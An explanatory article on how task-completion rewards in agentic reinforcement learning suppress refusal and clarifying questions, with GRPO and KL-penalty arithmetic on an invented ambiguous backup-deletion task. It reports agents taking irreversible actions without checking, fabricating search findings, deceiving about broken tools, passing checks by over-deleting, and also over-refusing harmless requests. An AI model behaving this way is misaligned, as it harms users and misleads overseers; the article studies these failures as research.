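# How task-completion rewards penalize refusal and caution in agentic reinforcement learning

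## How agents are trained on task success, and what caution means

A language-model agent is a language model that can use tools. It runs a search, edits a file or clicks a button, reads the result, and chooses its next action. Developers train many such agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks repeatedly, each attempt receives a score, and training makes the behavior in high-scoring attempts more likely. *SENTINEL* (2026), a paper on training tool-using agents from their own failures, calls this training agentic reinforcement learning when the agent acts over several steps in an environment that executes its tool calls.

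The score is often an outcome reward, which depends only on the end result. It is 1 if a program finds the task complete and 0 otherwise. An agent gets 0 if it tries and fails or if it declines a harmful task, and usually also if it stops to ask which of two files the user meant. Training on task success may therefore teach agents not to refuse, ask or stop, even when users would want them to. "Caution" here covers all three behaviors.

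### The stages of training

Reinforcement learning on tool tasks comes late in a model's training. Developers begin with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. The pretrained model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. In an example from Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a model asked for the capital of France may continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy.

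Instruction tuning turns this text predictor into an assistant. It relies mainly on supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate good responses that developers supply for sample requests. Developers usually follow this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people compare responses, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the assistant is trained to produce responses that the second model scores highly. Models learn to refuse harmful requests in these stages, but they sometimes learn to refuse harmless ones too, so a drop in refusals is not always bad. Lambert recalls, for example, chat models in 2023 that refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, a routine computing operation.

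The next stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer. In Tülu 3, an open model that Lambert helped build, this was a small last step that used about ten thousand prompts, after roughly a million imitation examples and a million preference pairs. Its share of training has grown a great deal since, first with models that reason at length and then with coding agents. Lambert describes Xiaomi's recipe for its MiMo-V2-Flash model as the first documented case of a newer pattern. The recipe begins with general SFT, trains separate specialist models with more SFT and extensive reinforcement learning, and then has one final model learn from all the specialists.

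A model has usually learned some caution before it enters reinforcement learning on tool tasks, but the order of training stages varies. DeepSeek returned to SFT and preference-based rewards after R1's large reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, reports both training on real software engineering work and specialized safety training against harmful tasks and malicious instructions hidden in content. A released model's caution reflects all of these stages, so it is hard to attribute to any one of them.

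### One training step

Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, train a model to operate a desktop computer. Each task consists of a starting state of the machine, a checking program and an instruction, such as to sort a spreadsheet by date and save it under a new name. The model receives a screenshot, chooses a mouse or keyboard action, and repeats this until it stops or runs out of steps. One complete attempt is called a rollout.

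The model makes several rollouts of the same task from the same starting state. After each one, the program inspects the final state of the machine to see whether a file with the new name exists and its rows are in order, then returns a reward between 0 and 1. The training algorithm compares each reward with the group's average and adjusts the model to make the actions in above-average rollouts more likely and those in below-average rollouts less likely. This process repeats with other tasks.

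If every rollout in a group earns the same reward, comparing them provides no training signal, so Kang and colleagues discard such groups. Many developers try to avoid these groups by screening problems in advance. Lambert reports that several teams keep only problems that the starting model solves between 20 and 80 percent of the time.

This kind of learning is on-policy, meaning that the model learns from outputs it has just produced. In SFT, the examples come from elsewhere, such as people or a stronger model, and may look nothing like what the model would have done. On-policy training can only strengthen or weaken behavior that appears in the rollouts, so an agent that never asks a question during training is neither rewarded nor penalized for asking.

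### Forms of caution

The agent benchmark *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) defines abstention as refusing, asking for clarification or otherwise withholding a critical action when acting would be incorrect, harmful or unsupported by what the agent knows. This definition covers several behaviors with different triggers.

The most familiar form of caution is refusing a harmful request, as when a user asks how to launder money and the agent declines. Refusal can also be partial. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a shift toward "safe-completions", in which the model gives as much help as the safety policy allows. For example, it might answer a biology question in general terms but leave out the actionable detail.

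An agent may also say that it cannot do a harmless task, for example because the search index holds no answer or the code needs hardware that the machine lacks. Asking for missing information is different because the task becomes possible once the user replies, such as when someone asks about a picture but forgets to attach it. According to OpenAI's September 2026 launch page for *GPT-6 Astra*, the model is supposed to use judgment, filling routine gaps itself and asking only when the answer could change the outcome.

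Caution also means confirming with the user before an irreversible step. Liu and colleagues describe an agent told to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. Frontier models cancelled first, found no suitable seat, and then reported the problem, which left the traveler with no flight. A careful agent would have checked availability and gone back to the user before cancelling. Timing matters here in a way it does not for a chatbot, because an apology after the cancellation does not restore the booking. In 97 of the benchmark's 263 task pairs, the agent can discover the reason to hold back only by using the tools, partway through the task.

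Choosing a safer route falls outside Liu and colleagues' definition because the agent still completes the task. In an example from Kang and colleagues, an agent recognizes that it has landed on a counterfeit website, switches to the official domain and completes the task there. An agent that takes a safer route can still earn the full outcome reward of 1, whereas an agent that refuses cannot, and one that asks a question can do so only if the training environment includes someone to answer it.

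### What an automatic check can and cannot see

The exact-match check common in question answering compares the agent's final answer with a stored one. A match earns 1 and anything else earns 0, so "Unknown" scores the same as a fabricated name. If the agent has a 10 percent chance of guessing right, guessing earns 0.1 on average, while answering "Unknown" earns nothing. *To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that this binary reward gives search agents no supervision about when to abstain.

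A test suite for code has the same limitation. It runs the agent's program on known inputs and checks the outputs, so an agent that writes no program because the specification contradicts itself fails just like an agent that writes a bad one. Some developers give partial credit for each test passed, which is slightly worse for the agent that stopped, because a half-working program now scores higher than no program.

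Before Kang and colleagues accept a task for training, they run its final-state check on the untouched starting state and require a reward of about zero. Otherwise, an idle agent would get credit. But an agent that refuses at once leaves the machine in the same state, so it also earns about zero. Final-state checks can also miss recklessness, because an agent can trigger a hazard and then restore the files. For tasks with hazards, Kang and colleagues therefore add a detector that inspects the environment after every step. The detector distinguishes the safe route from the unsafe one, but it does not reward refusal. They teach refusal of harmful tasks separately, by imitation, because such tasks have no legitimate completion for a program to detect.

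The end result of a task doesn't show whether the agent should have acted, so it can't separate justified caution from failure. Liu and colleagues had to build that information into their benchmark. Each task has two versions that differ in a single detail, one where the agent should act and one where it should hold back. A program checks whether the agent took the critical action, and a language model judges what the agent told the user. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both versions correctly in 59.5 percent of pairs. Skill at solving tasks was largely independent of skill at abstaining. This is consistent with the idea that training for success improves task-solving more than caution, but a comparison of finished models cannot establish the cause.

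Rewarding all caution does not solve the problem either. Zhang and colleagues tried a flat reward of 0.05 for declining to answer, against 1 for a correct answer. When the agent began reinforcement learning without first being trained to imitate good searches, it learned to refuse 99.9 percent of questions. This probably happened because rollouts are compared within a group, so when none finds the answer, refusals score highest, however small the bonus.

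OpenAI took a different approach to this problem with GPT-5. The model's system card acknowledges that reinforcement learning can teach a model to be overconfident or to trick its graders, because successful attempts earn a high reward. OpenAI built tasks that it knew were partly or wholly impossible, with disabled tools or missing inputs, and rewarded the model for honestly admitting that it could not complete them. In a test with broken browsing tools, the rate of deceptive responses was 11 percent for GPT-5's reasoning model and 61 percent for its predecessor, o3. The two models differ in many other ways, so this training may not account for the whole improvement. The method also works only for tasks that the designers themselves made impossible.

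*Search Engines Never Say No* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026) tested agents with the relevant Wikipedia articles removed from the search index and a search tool that reported finding nothing reliable. Two general-purpose Qwen3 models abstained on 97 percent of the unanswerable questions, up from 23 percent with the ordinary tool. Search-R1, an agent trained with a reward for matching the reference answer exactly, abstained on fewer than 1 percent. It searched more, and in 72 percent of its wrong attempts its reasoning reported a finding it had never seen. This is consistent with the reward having taught it always to answer, but the comparison does not isolate the reward's effect, because Search-R1 was built on an older Qwen model and ran with its own prompt. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 also abstained on only about 3 percent of the questions, although they answered 39 percent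 correctly from memory.

### Two expectations about caution

Researchers have reasons to expect opposite effects from rewarding task success. One view is that it reduces caution. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (Yang, Padarha and colleagues, 2025) describes two competing training stages. Instruction tuning teaches the model to refuse a harmful request or divert it into a harmless search, while the search reward favors queries that closely mirror the request, because those find answers. More training on the search reward should then weaken what the model learned from instruction tuning.

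The other view is that on-policy training changes little beyond the behavior it rewards. Each update works on outputs the model already tends to produce, rather than on examples far from them, so most of its behavior can stay the same. Lambert cites an experiment by Chu and colleagues in which models learned to navigate city streets with compass directions and were then tested with "left" and "right". Reinforcement learning raised accuracy per step on the changed test from 80.8 to 91.8 percent, while SFT on the same task lowered it to 1.3 percent. The experiment measured a skill, however, and whether refusals survive in the same way would need to be tested separately.

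The usual measure of how far a model has moved in training is KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. For two versions of a model, it can be computed by taking text the new version writes and averaging how much higher the new version's log probability for that text is than the old version's. It is zero when the two behave identically, and it changes if the roles of old and new are swapped. Many training setups include a KL penalty, which penalizes the model for moving away from the starting model. In its common form, the penalty is heavy when the model starts doing things the starting model would almost never have done, and much lighter when it stops doing something the starting model did only occasionally, so it does little to preserve an occasional clarifying question. Lambert notes that many developers of reasoning models have dropped the penalty,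 so any remaining closeness to the starting model has to come from on-policy learning itself.

### Direct penalty and spillover

The two expectations are easier to compare by asking whether the agent was ever cautious during training. Sometimes the agent asked a question or declined in some rollouts, other rollouts of the same task scored higher, and the update made caution less likely. This direct penalty requires that going ahead sometimes succeeds. If a task is impossible and the check is sound, every rollout gets 0, so the group provides no signal and an honest "I cannot do this" is not penalized. The pressure comes from tasks where going ahead can earn reward. For example, the agent correctly guesses which file the user meant, or it deletes something without asking and the checking program does not test for the deletion. A check that the agent can pass without doing the task has the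 same effect, because then even an impossible task has a rollout that succeeds.

Spillover is a change in caution on kinds of input that the training never contained. Yang and colleagues trained their search models on ordinary trivia and encyclopedia questions, rewarding exact answers and correct format, and then tested them on harmful requests. Because the training contained no harmful requests, it could not have directly penalized refusing them. If the models still search more readily for harmful material after training, the change has spread from what they learned on harmless questions.

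The view that on-policy training leaves unrewarded behavior alone is strictly a prediction about spillover. A direct penalty trains the model to change, and closeness to the starting model can at most slow or limit that change. Distinguishing spillover from a direct penalty in real cases is hard because it requires knowing the training tasks and what the model did on them. Academic groups can usually supply this information, but the makers of the leading commercial models, as Lambert points out, have not published full details of how they train.

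## One ambiguous task worked through

Suppose an agent with access to a company's file server gets the instruction "delete the old backups". It lists the directory and finds two folders that fit, `backups_2023` and `backups_old`. The person who wrote the task meant `backups_2023`. The checking program returns 1 if that folder is gone and the other remains, and 0 otherwise. Nobody answers questions in this training environment, so an agent that asks which folder the user means ends its attempt there and gets 0. The task and its numbers are invented for illustration.

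### Eight rollouts

The model attempts the task eight times. It deletes the intended folder in five rollouts, deletes the wrong one in two, and asks for clarification in one. The rewards are therefore five 1s and three 0s.

A common algorithm for learning from such a group is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It turns each rollout's comparison with the group average into a number called the advantage, whose sign determines whether training makes the rollout more or less likely:

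advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

The mean reward is 5/8, or 0.625. The standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary within the group, is about 0.484. Each success gets (1 − 0.625) ÷ 0.484, or about +0.77. Each wrong deletion gets (0 − 0.625) ÷ 0.484, or about −1.29, and so does the question. Some implementations divide by seven instead of eight for the standard deviation, which would give +0.72 and −1.21. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on policy optimization, notes that the estimate depends on this convention, but the signs do not change.

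In *DeepSeekMath*'s version, every token (a word or piece of a word) in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage. The −1.29 therefore applies to the agent's question and to the earlier steps, where the agent listed the directory and noticed that two folders fit. Every successful rollout receives +0.77, including any that deleted the first matching folder without looking for a second.

Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that, with rewards of 0 and 1, the update for one task moves the model toward the average successful rollout and away from the average unsuccessful one, by an amount proportional to the group's standard deviation. In the backup example, the question makes up a third of the unsuccessful average.

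If seven rollouts delete the wrong folder and one asks, every reward is 0, which is also the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the group gives no training signal. Groups with identical rewards are common. Bay and Yearick estimate that 44 percent of groups of eight would be all correct or all incorrect on Big-Math, a collection of about 216,000 mathematics problems with measured solve rates. Such groups don't penalize asking, but every group with a success does, because a question scores 0, the lowest possible reward, and so falls below the mean. Asking can therefore never earn a positive advantage.

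### The group mean as the bar

The standard deviation is positive whenever rewards differ, so a rollout's advantage has the same sign as the difference between its reward and the group mean. Training therefore reinforces the cautious rollout, which asks a question, only if its reward exceeds the group mean. Although that mean includes the cautious rollout's own reward, this is the same as requiring its reward to exceed the average of the seven rollouts that acted, because in a group of eight, the gap between a reward and the full mean is always 7/8 of the gap between that reward and the average of the other seven.

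One remedy is to penalize wrong deletions, for example by scoring a success +1, a question 0 and a wrong deletion −1. *TIAR* (2026), which presents a method for training models to abstain, points out that the group mean is then the number of correct rollouts minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the group size. For the original group, the mean is (5 − 2)/8, or 0.375, and the standard deviation is about 0.857. The question's advantage is therefore about −0.44, compared with −1.60 for a wrong deletion. Asking now scores better than deleting the wrong folder, but training still makes asking less likely. If two rollouts succeed and five delete the wrong folder, the mean is −0.375 and the question's advantage is +0.44, so training makes asking more likely.

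The table gives the question's advantage in groups with one question and seven attempts to act.

| Successes among the seven attempts | Question's advantage if a wrong deletion scores 0 | Question's advantage if a wrong deletion scores −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +2.65 |
| 2 | −0.58 | +0.44 |
| 3 | −0.77 | +0.13 |
| 4 | −1.00 | −0.13 |
| 5 | −1.29 | −0.44 |
| 7 | −2.65 | −2.65 |

Even when a wrong deletion scores −1, guessing scores higher on average than asking whenever most guesses succeed. Whether that is a fault depends on how much harm a wrong deletion does, which a fixed penalty of −1 doesn't reflect. If the server keeps deleted files for a month, an agent that guesses right five times in seven may be more useful than one that asks, but if deletion is permanent, deleting the wrong folder two times in seven is far too often.

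The designer could also raise the reward for asking, but that would raise the group mean and reduce how far each success scores above it. *TIAR* reports a 0.76 percent loss of accuracy from a version that changed the abstention reward in this way.

How fast questions disappear depends partly on how common they are. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) derive the average push on a choice between two kinds of response, using a version of GRPO that subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. If the model picks one option with probability h, the push is proportional to h(1 − h) times the difference in average reward. If the agent goes from asking in one rollout out of eight to one out of a hundred, the push against asking becomes about eleven times weaker, because most groups no longer contain a question to compare. Recovery is also slow, because if the developer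 later changes the reward to favor asking, the push toward asking is just as weak at first.

### When acting pays

The comparison with the group mean leads to a threshold for acting. Let p be the chance that acting succeeds, a the reward for caution, and λ (lambda) the penalty for a bad failure. Acting earns 1 with probability p and loses λ with probability 1 − p, so its average reward is p − λ(1 − p), which equals p(1 + λ) − λ. Acting beats caution when this exceeds a, which rearranges to:

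p > (a + λ) ÷ (1 + λ)

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) derives the case where caution receives a reward of 0. Bottman and Oblomkov trace the underlying comparison to C. Chow's 1970 rule for when a classifier should decline to classify.

With a = 0 and λ = 1, the threshold is one half, so the last column of the table changes sign between three and four successes out of seven. For asking to score higher than guessing when guesses succeed five times in seven, the penalty for a wrong deletion would have to exceed 2.5 points if a stays at 0. Alternatively, with no penalty for failure, the reward for asking would have to exceed about 0.71. A user who would rather answer fifty questions than lose the wrong folder would want a λ of about 50, which puts the threshold at 98 percent.

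An ordinary outcome reward sets both a and λ to 0. The threshold is then 0, so acting has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of success is above zero.

### Right-or-wrong grading

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, make this argument for tests in general. They define a grader as binary if it scores every response 0 or 1 and gives 0 to every abstention. A model that does not know the correct answer must still give at least one answer some chance of being right, whatever its beliefs. Giving that answer scores more than 0 on average, while abstaining always scores 0, so abstaining is never the best response.

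Kalai and colleagues illustrate the consequence with two models that are identical except that one signals uncertainty when unsure and the other always guesses. The model that guesses gets the higher score. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way, including SWE-bench, which tests whether a model's changes to a software project pass its unit tests. They note that such grading gives no credit for asking for clarification either.

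Their argument is mainly about benchmarks, which influence training indirectly because developers want their models to rank well. In reinforcement learning on an outcome reward, the influence is direct because the score determines each update. The mathematics is hard to dispute. It is less clear how much of a finished model's overconfidence comes from the grading, because they identify the best policy under that grading without showing that training reaches it.

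The backup task also falls outside Kalai and colleagues' argument in one respect. They consider only errors that someone could recognize from the prompt and response alone, which excludes cases such as a user who asks about phones but means landlines. The ambiguity between the two folders is of the same kind. The conclusion still holds for the folders because the program checks for the one the task's author meant, so a guess has some chance of passing. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that they treat all errors as equally bad, which matters more for deletions than for trivia.

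"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that test instructions state the penalty for a mistake. The model is told to answer only if it is more than t confident. It scores 0 for "I don't know" and loses t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Substituting that penalty for λ, with a = 0, makes the threshold exactly t. If the required confidence is 90 percent, for example, a wrong answer loses nine points. The backup agent would similarly be told how confident it must be before it deletes anything.

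### Experiments on the threshold

Bottman and Oblomkov tested the rule by training a small Qwen model on grade-school mathematics. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. Before training, the model was right 70.1 percent of the time when it answered, so abstaining should score better on average once λ exceeds about 2.34. In two runs with λ at a quarter of that value, the trained model abstained on 1 and 3 percent of new problems. With λ at four times that value, it abstained on at least 99 percent in both runs, including every problem that the original model had solved in all eight tries. The threshold predicted the direction of training, but the model had learned a general habit of answering or abstaining instead of judging each problem separately.

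In a run with the penalty a quarter above the tipping point, the model kept answering 94 percent of the problems, contrary to the simple prediction. Within 40 steps, its accuracy had risen past the 75 percent that this penalty requires, so answering earned more reward than not answering. The p in the formula therefore changes as the model learns. An agent trained on many tasks like the backup one might learn which folder task writers usually mean. Its guesses would then succeed more often, and guessing would earn more than asking by a wider margin, even if real users have different habits from the task writers.

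Yang, Zeng and Li (2026), in *EchoSpec*, studied a case with no penalty for wrong answers. They trained a search agent with an exact-match reward on questions that all had answers in the search index, then tested it on other questions after deleting the supporting evidence. Abstention fell from 47 percent to between 3 and 14 percent within 100 training steps, across three runs. This fits a threshold of zero, since abstaining on the training questions could never earn the reward. However, the models they tested abstained only 5 to 10 percentage points more often when the evidence was missing than when it was present, so much of the abstention that training removed was already poorly matched to whether the evidence was missing.

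The same incentive appears within a single long attempt. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to play Minesweeper, a puzzle in which revealing a hidden mine ends the game. The model had 12 turns and could give up on finishing the board by making safe moves until its turns ran out. When only a finished board earned reward, it hit a mine in 17 percent of games, mostly in the later turns. Late in a game that is going badly, a safe move that cannot finish the board earns nothing, but a risky move might still lead to a reward. With a reward of 0.5 for surviving and a modified training objective, the model hit a mine in 6 percent of games.

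### How the division changes the threshold

The threshold compares average rewards, but standard GRPO also divides by each group's standard deviation, which changes how much each group counts. He et al. show that when a group contains only two different rewards, the size of the gap between them cancels out. In a group of seven wrong deletions and one question, the question's advantage is +2.65 whether the penalty for a wrong deletion is 0.1 points or 10.

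This can give a small penalty a much larger effect than the threshold suggests. Suppose the penalty is 0.1 and guesses succeed 20 percent of the time. The threshold is about 9 percent, so guessing earns more on average than asking. But in a group with one question and seven guesses, every guess fails about 21 percent of the time, and the question then gets an advantage of +2.65. Otherwise its advantage is negative, though usually modest. The question's advantage averages about +0.29 across many such groups, so training makes asking more likely even though it earns less.

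The *EchoSpec* experiments produced such a collapse. With a penalty of 0.1 and the usual division, the agent was abstaining on 61 to 79 percent of answerable questions within 50 steps. Yang, Zeng and Li therefore subtract the mean but skip the division, as do He and colleagues and a GRPO variant called Dr. GRPO. Under a plain outcome reward, the division cannot promote caution in this way, because a group with no success gives no signal.

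### What the sum omits

The p in the formula is the chance of passing the check, which may differ from the chance of doing what the user wanted. If the checking program tests only whether `backups_2023` is gone, the agent can delete both folders and pass every time. The penalty for failure then never applies, however large it is, and a rollout that asks a question in a group of such rollouts gets the worst advantage in the table.

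A better detector solves only part of this problem. With the hazard detector that Kang and colleagues use, a reckless success and stopping both earn 0. The detector lowers p in the formula but leaves λ at 0, so a risky attempt still has a higher expected reward than stopping if it sometimes avoids the hazard.

The sum also assumes that at least one rollout asks. If the agent asks 1 percent of the time, only about 8 percent of groups of eight contain a question, and the other groups provide no comparison between asking and acting. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) fine-tuned Qwen models on conversations that included clarification, and before reinforcement learning the models asked for clarification on none of the ambiguous test questions. Their method rewards informative questions, but that reward has no effect on a rollout without one.

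A model that never asks during training avoids the direct penalty for asking, but it may still become less likely to ask. The probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1, so making successful deletions more likely leaves less for everything else. Bottman and Oblomkov list as a known result that GRPO can lower the probability even of correct actions that it does not sample. If developers use a KL penalty, it separately pushes the model toward the starting model's behavior.

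Many developers also penalize long responses or extra steps, and the effect on caution depends on whether asking a question shortens or lengthens the attempt. In the backup task, a question ends the attempt early. Suppose each step loses 0.01 points, the attempt that asks takes three steps, and each attempt that wrongly deletes files takes six. In a group with no success, the attempt that asks now scores −0.03 and the others −0.06. After dividing by the group's standard deviation, this small difference becomes an advantage of +2.65 for asking, so training pushes the agent to stop early on tasks it cannot do. In a group with five successes, the attempt that asks still scores far below the mean. If a simulated user did answer, asking would usually add steps, and the same penalty would count against it.

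GRPO's original loss has a subtler length effect because it averages over the tokens in each response. If a rollout that ends in a question has 200 tokens and a failed deletion has 2,000, the same negative advantage penalizes each token of the shorter one ten times as much. *OR Else* notes that Dr. GRPO corrects a bias that can favor longer responses. Some designers also exempt cautious responses from length penalties. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) sets the length term to zero when the model correctly abstains on an underspecified question or correctly answers a well-defined one. This requires knowing in advance which questions are underspecified.

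## What staying close to the starting model protects

An outcome reward pushes the backup agent toward guessing, but the agent may start reinforcement learning with cautious habits from earlier training. There is good evidence that on-policy training preserves most of what a model already knows. If it also preserves caution, the incentive to guess matters much less.

### Forgetting and distance

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of old abilities during new training. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared how much of it SFT and reinforcement learning cause. They trained a small language model, Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool calls, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For each task, they trained one group of models with SFT and another with reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning used a reward of 0 or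 1 and no KL penalty, so the objective did not penalize the model for moving away from its starting point.

They then tested the language models on unrelated benchmarks of common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness, instruction following and programming. A gentler training run learns less and forgets less, so they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach. With reinforcement learning, accuracy on the new task rose while scores on the unrelated benchmarks hardly changed. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) reached similar accuracy only when those scores fell, and in mathematics even small gains came with a sharp drop.

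To find out why, they built a miniature version that they could train to completion. A small network first learned to classify pictures of clothing and to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured its accuracy on clothing. The network could answer with any digit of the right parity, so many patterns of answers were equally correct. SFT trained it on one arbitrary pattern, such as 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one, whereas reinforcement learning rewarded any correct pattern.

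In the miniature network, the loss of accuracy on clothing closely followed the KL divergence between the starting and trained networks, measured on the digits. A single curve fitted to the SFT and reinforcement learning runs together accounted for 96 percent of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). Changes in the network's weights were much poorer predictors, with R² between 0.34 and 0.58. For the language models, the same kind of fit gave a weaker but still strong relationship, with an R² of 0.71.

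Shenfeld and colleagues also worked out which distribution of correct answers was closest to the starting model's own, and trained a model on it with SFT. This model forgot even less than the one trained by reinforcement learning. Forgetting therefore seems to depend on how far the trained model ends up from the starting one, and reinforcement learning does well because it tends to end up nearby. In a comparison of four algorithms, the two that trained on the model's own outputs caused little forgetting, whether or not they also learned from failures.

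These results make a strong case for staying close to the starting model. On-policy training changes a model only slightly, and a model that changes little while learning a new task tends to lose little elsewhere, so an agent trained this way should keep its refusals along with its other behavior. However, none of the benchmarks tests refusing or asking for clarification, so applying these results to caution is an inference.

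### A weaker link in a second study

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) independently reached the same main result in *Retaining by Doing*, using Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of up to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on instruction following, general knowledge or Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. SFT on Countdown raised Llama 3.1 8B's puzzle score by 25.5 points but lowered its scores on other tasks by an average of 36.4 points. GRPO raised its puzzle score by 60.4 points and its other scores by half a point.

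The other tasks included two sets of safety prompts, which makes this evidence more relevant to caution than the evidence in *RL's Razor*. But the reported loss is an average over all the other tasks, so a modest fall in refusals might not show up in it.

Chen and colleagues found a looser link between forgetting and KL divergence. The correlation was 0.52, so a straight-line fit would explain about 27 percent of the variation. In one run, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on correct answers it had generated before training. Its divergence on the general knowledge task was only 3.0, but it lost 14 points elsewhere. A small Llama model trained with GRPO on the same task had a divergence of 4.1 and lost 0.3 points, while training it on Countdown produced a divergence of 70.6 with no loss elsewhere. Some of this scatter comes from comparing different models and tasks, and from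 estimating the divergence on just 100 examples. Even so, a small divergence on the new task doesn't guarantee that the model has kept its other abilities.

They also ran GRPO with and without a KL penalty and found about the same trade-off between learning and forgetting, except in Llama models trained on instruction following. The penalty therefore does not explain why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting. They attribute the effect to on-policy data and illustrate it with a simulation in which a model's probability distribution has two peaks, one for old knowledge and one near the new task. Training on the model's own samples shifts the second peak toward the new task and leaves the first unchanged, while training on outside examples draws probability away from the first.

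Two features of the simulation limit what it implies for caution. First, its ideal policy keeps three quarters of the total probability on the old peak, so keeping old knowledge is part of the objective, whereas the ideal policy for the backup task under an outcome reward includes no questions. Second, reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting when Chen and colleagues moved the new task farther from the model's existing peaks.

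### The nearest policy that always succeeds

Shenfeld and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why on-policy training stays close to the starting model. When rewards are 0 or 1, a training step roughly amounts to sampling many answers from the current model, keeping only the ones that pass, and adjusting the model toward this filtered distribution. Of all the distributions that always pass, the filtered one is closest to the current model, because filtering removes the failures and leaves the relative frequencies of the successes unchanged. Under certain mathematical conditions, repeating these steps leads to the policy closest to the starting model among all those that always succeed. Neural networks do not generally meet these conditions, as Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge, so the theorem describes a tendency.

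In the backup task, the filter keeps the successful deletions and discards the wrong deletions and the questions, so among policies that always succeed, the one closest to the starting model never asks.

Staying close to the starting model preserves careful habits that are compatible with success. If the starting model lists the directory first in 70 percent of its successful attempts, the closest policy that always succeeds does so in 70 percent of all its attempts. The same holds for choosing a safer route to the same result. Staying close does not protect refusing or asking a question that nobody answers, because neither earns the reward.

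### The best policy under a KL penalty

A developer who wants firmer protection can add a KL penalty. Writing π for the model in training and π_ref for the starting model, the objective becomes:

average reward − β × KL(π‖π_ref)

Lambert derives the policy that maximizes this. KL(π‖π_ref) is the average of ln(π/π_ref) over outputs that the new model produces, so the whole objective is the average of r − β ln(π/π_ref), where r is the reward. Dividing by −β turns the problem into minimizing the average of

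ln(π/π_ref) − r/β = ln[π ÷ (π_ref × exp(r/β))]

The expression π_ref × exp(r/β) would be a probability distribution if it added up to 1, so the next step is to divide it by its total, Z. The quantity to minimize is then the KL divergence between π and this rescaled distribution, minus the constant ln Z. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match. The best policy is therefore:

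π* = π_ref × exp(r/β) ÷ Z

Each response keeps its starting probability, multiplied by a factor that depends only on its reward. Suppose the starting model succeeds with probability s and is cautious with probability c, and caution earns 0. Successes grow by a factor of e^(1/β) before the division by Z, and everything else stays as it was. Z is then s·e^(1/β) + 1 − s, and the probability of caution falls to:

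c ÷ (s·e^(1/β) + 1 − s)

If the backup agent initially succeeds in half of its attempts, asks in a fifth and deletes the wrong folder in the rest, the best policy with β = 1 asks in about 11 percent of attempts. With β = 0.1, it asks in about one attempt in 55,000. With β = 0.05, the value Chen and colleagues used, it asks in fewer than one in a billion. Standard GRPO weakens the penalty further because it divides the reward by its standard deviation. For 0/1 rewards, that is at most 0.5, so the weight of the reward relative to the penalty at least doubles.

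Questions and wrong deletions both receive a reward of 0, so training makes them rarer by the same factor, and no value of β removes the mistakes while keeping the questions. If the best policy raises success from 50 to 95 percent, every kind of failure becomes a tenth as common, and questions fall from 20 percent of attempts to 2 percent. A β of about 5 would keep nine tenths of the questions, but success would rise only from 50 to 55 percent.

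Real training runs usually stop before they reach this optimum, so the formula shows where the objective leads, not how much caution a given run will remove. Before that point, a heavier penalty can slow the change. *Where to Look* (2026), a paper on models that explore a scene to reach a target viewpoint, reports a decline that a heavier penalty reduced but did not prevent. The starting model succeeded 24.8 percent of the time. After GRPO, success fell to 15.0 percent with β = 0.05 and 9.4 percent with β = 0.01. The model also got worse at judging when to stop, more so under the lighter penalty.

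### The price of removing caution

The KL penalty protects caution poorly because a model can lose its caution without moving far from the starting model. Suppose the starting model asks in a fraction c of attempts, and the new model behaves the same way except that it never asks, with the freed probability spread proportionally over all other responses. Each of those responses becomes 1/(1 − c) times as likely, so KL(π‖π_ref) is −ln(1 − c). This is 0.22 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) if the starting model asked in 20 percent of attempts, and 0.05 nats if it asked in 5 percent. Over an attempt of 2,000 tokens, 0.22 nats averages about 0.0001 nats per token, which a developer could easily miss among the other changes that training produces.

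The model's gain is larger. In the example, success rises from 50 to 62.5 percent when the agent stops asking, which adds 0.125 to the average reward, while the penalty subtracts 0.22β. Asking no questions therefore scores higher than keeping them all when β is below about 0.56.

The result depends on the direction of the divergence. KL(π‖π_ref) averages over what the new model does, and a model that never asks contributes no questions to that average. KL(π_ref‖π) averages over what the starting model did, so its questions still count, and the divergence grows without limit as the new model's probability of asking approaches zero. The table shows both directions for a model that originally asked in 20 percent of attempts.

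| Attempts in which the new model asks | KL(π‖π_ref), in nats | KL(π_ref‖π), in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 1% | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| 0.1% | 0.22 | 0.88 |
| 0.001% | 0.22 | 1.80 |
| Never | 0.22 | Infinite |

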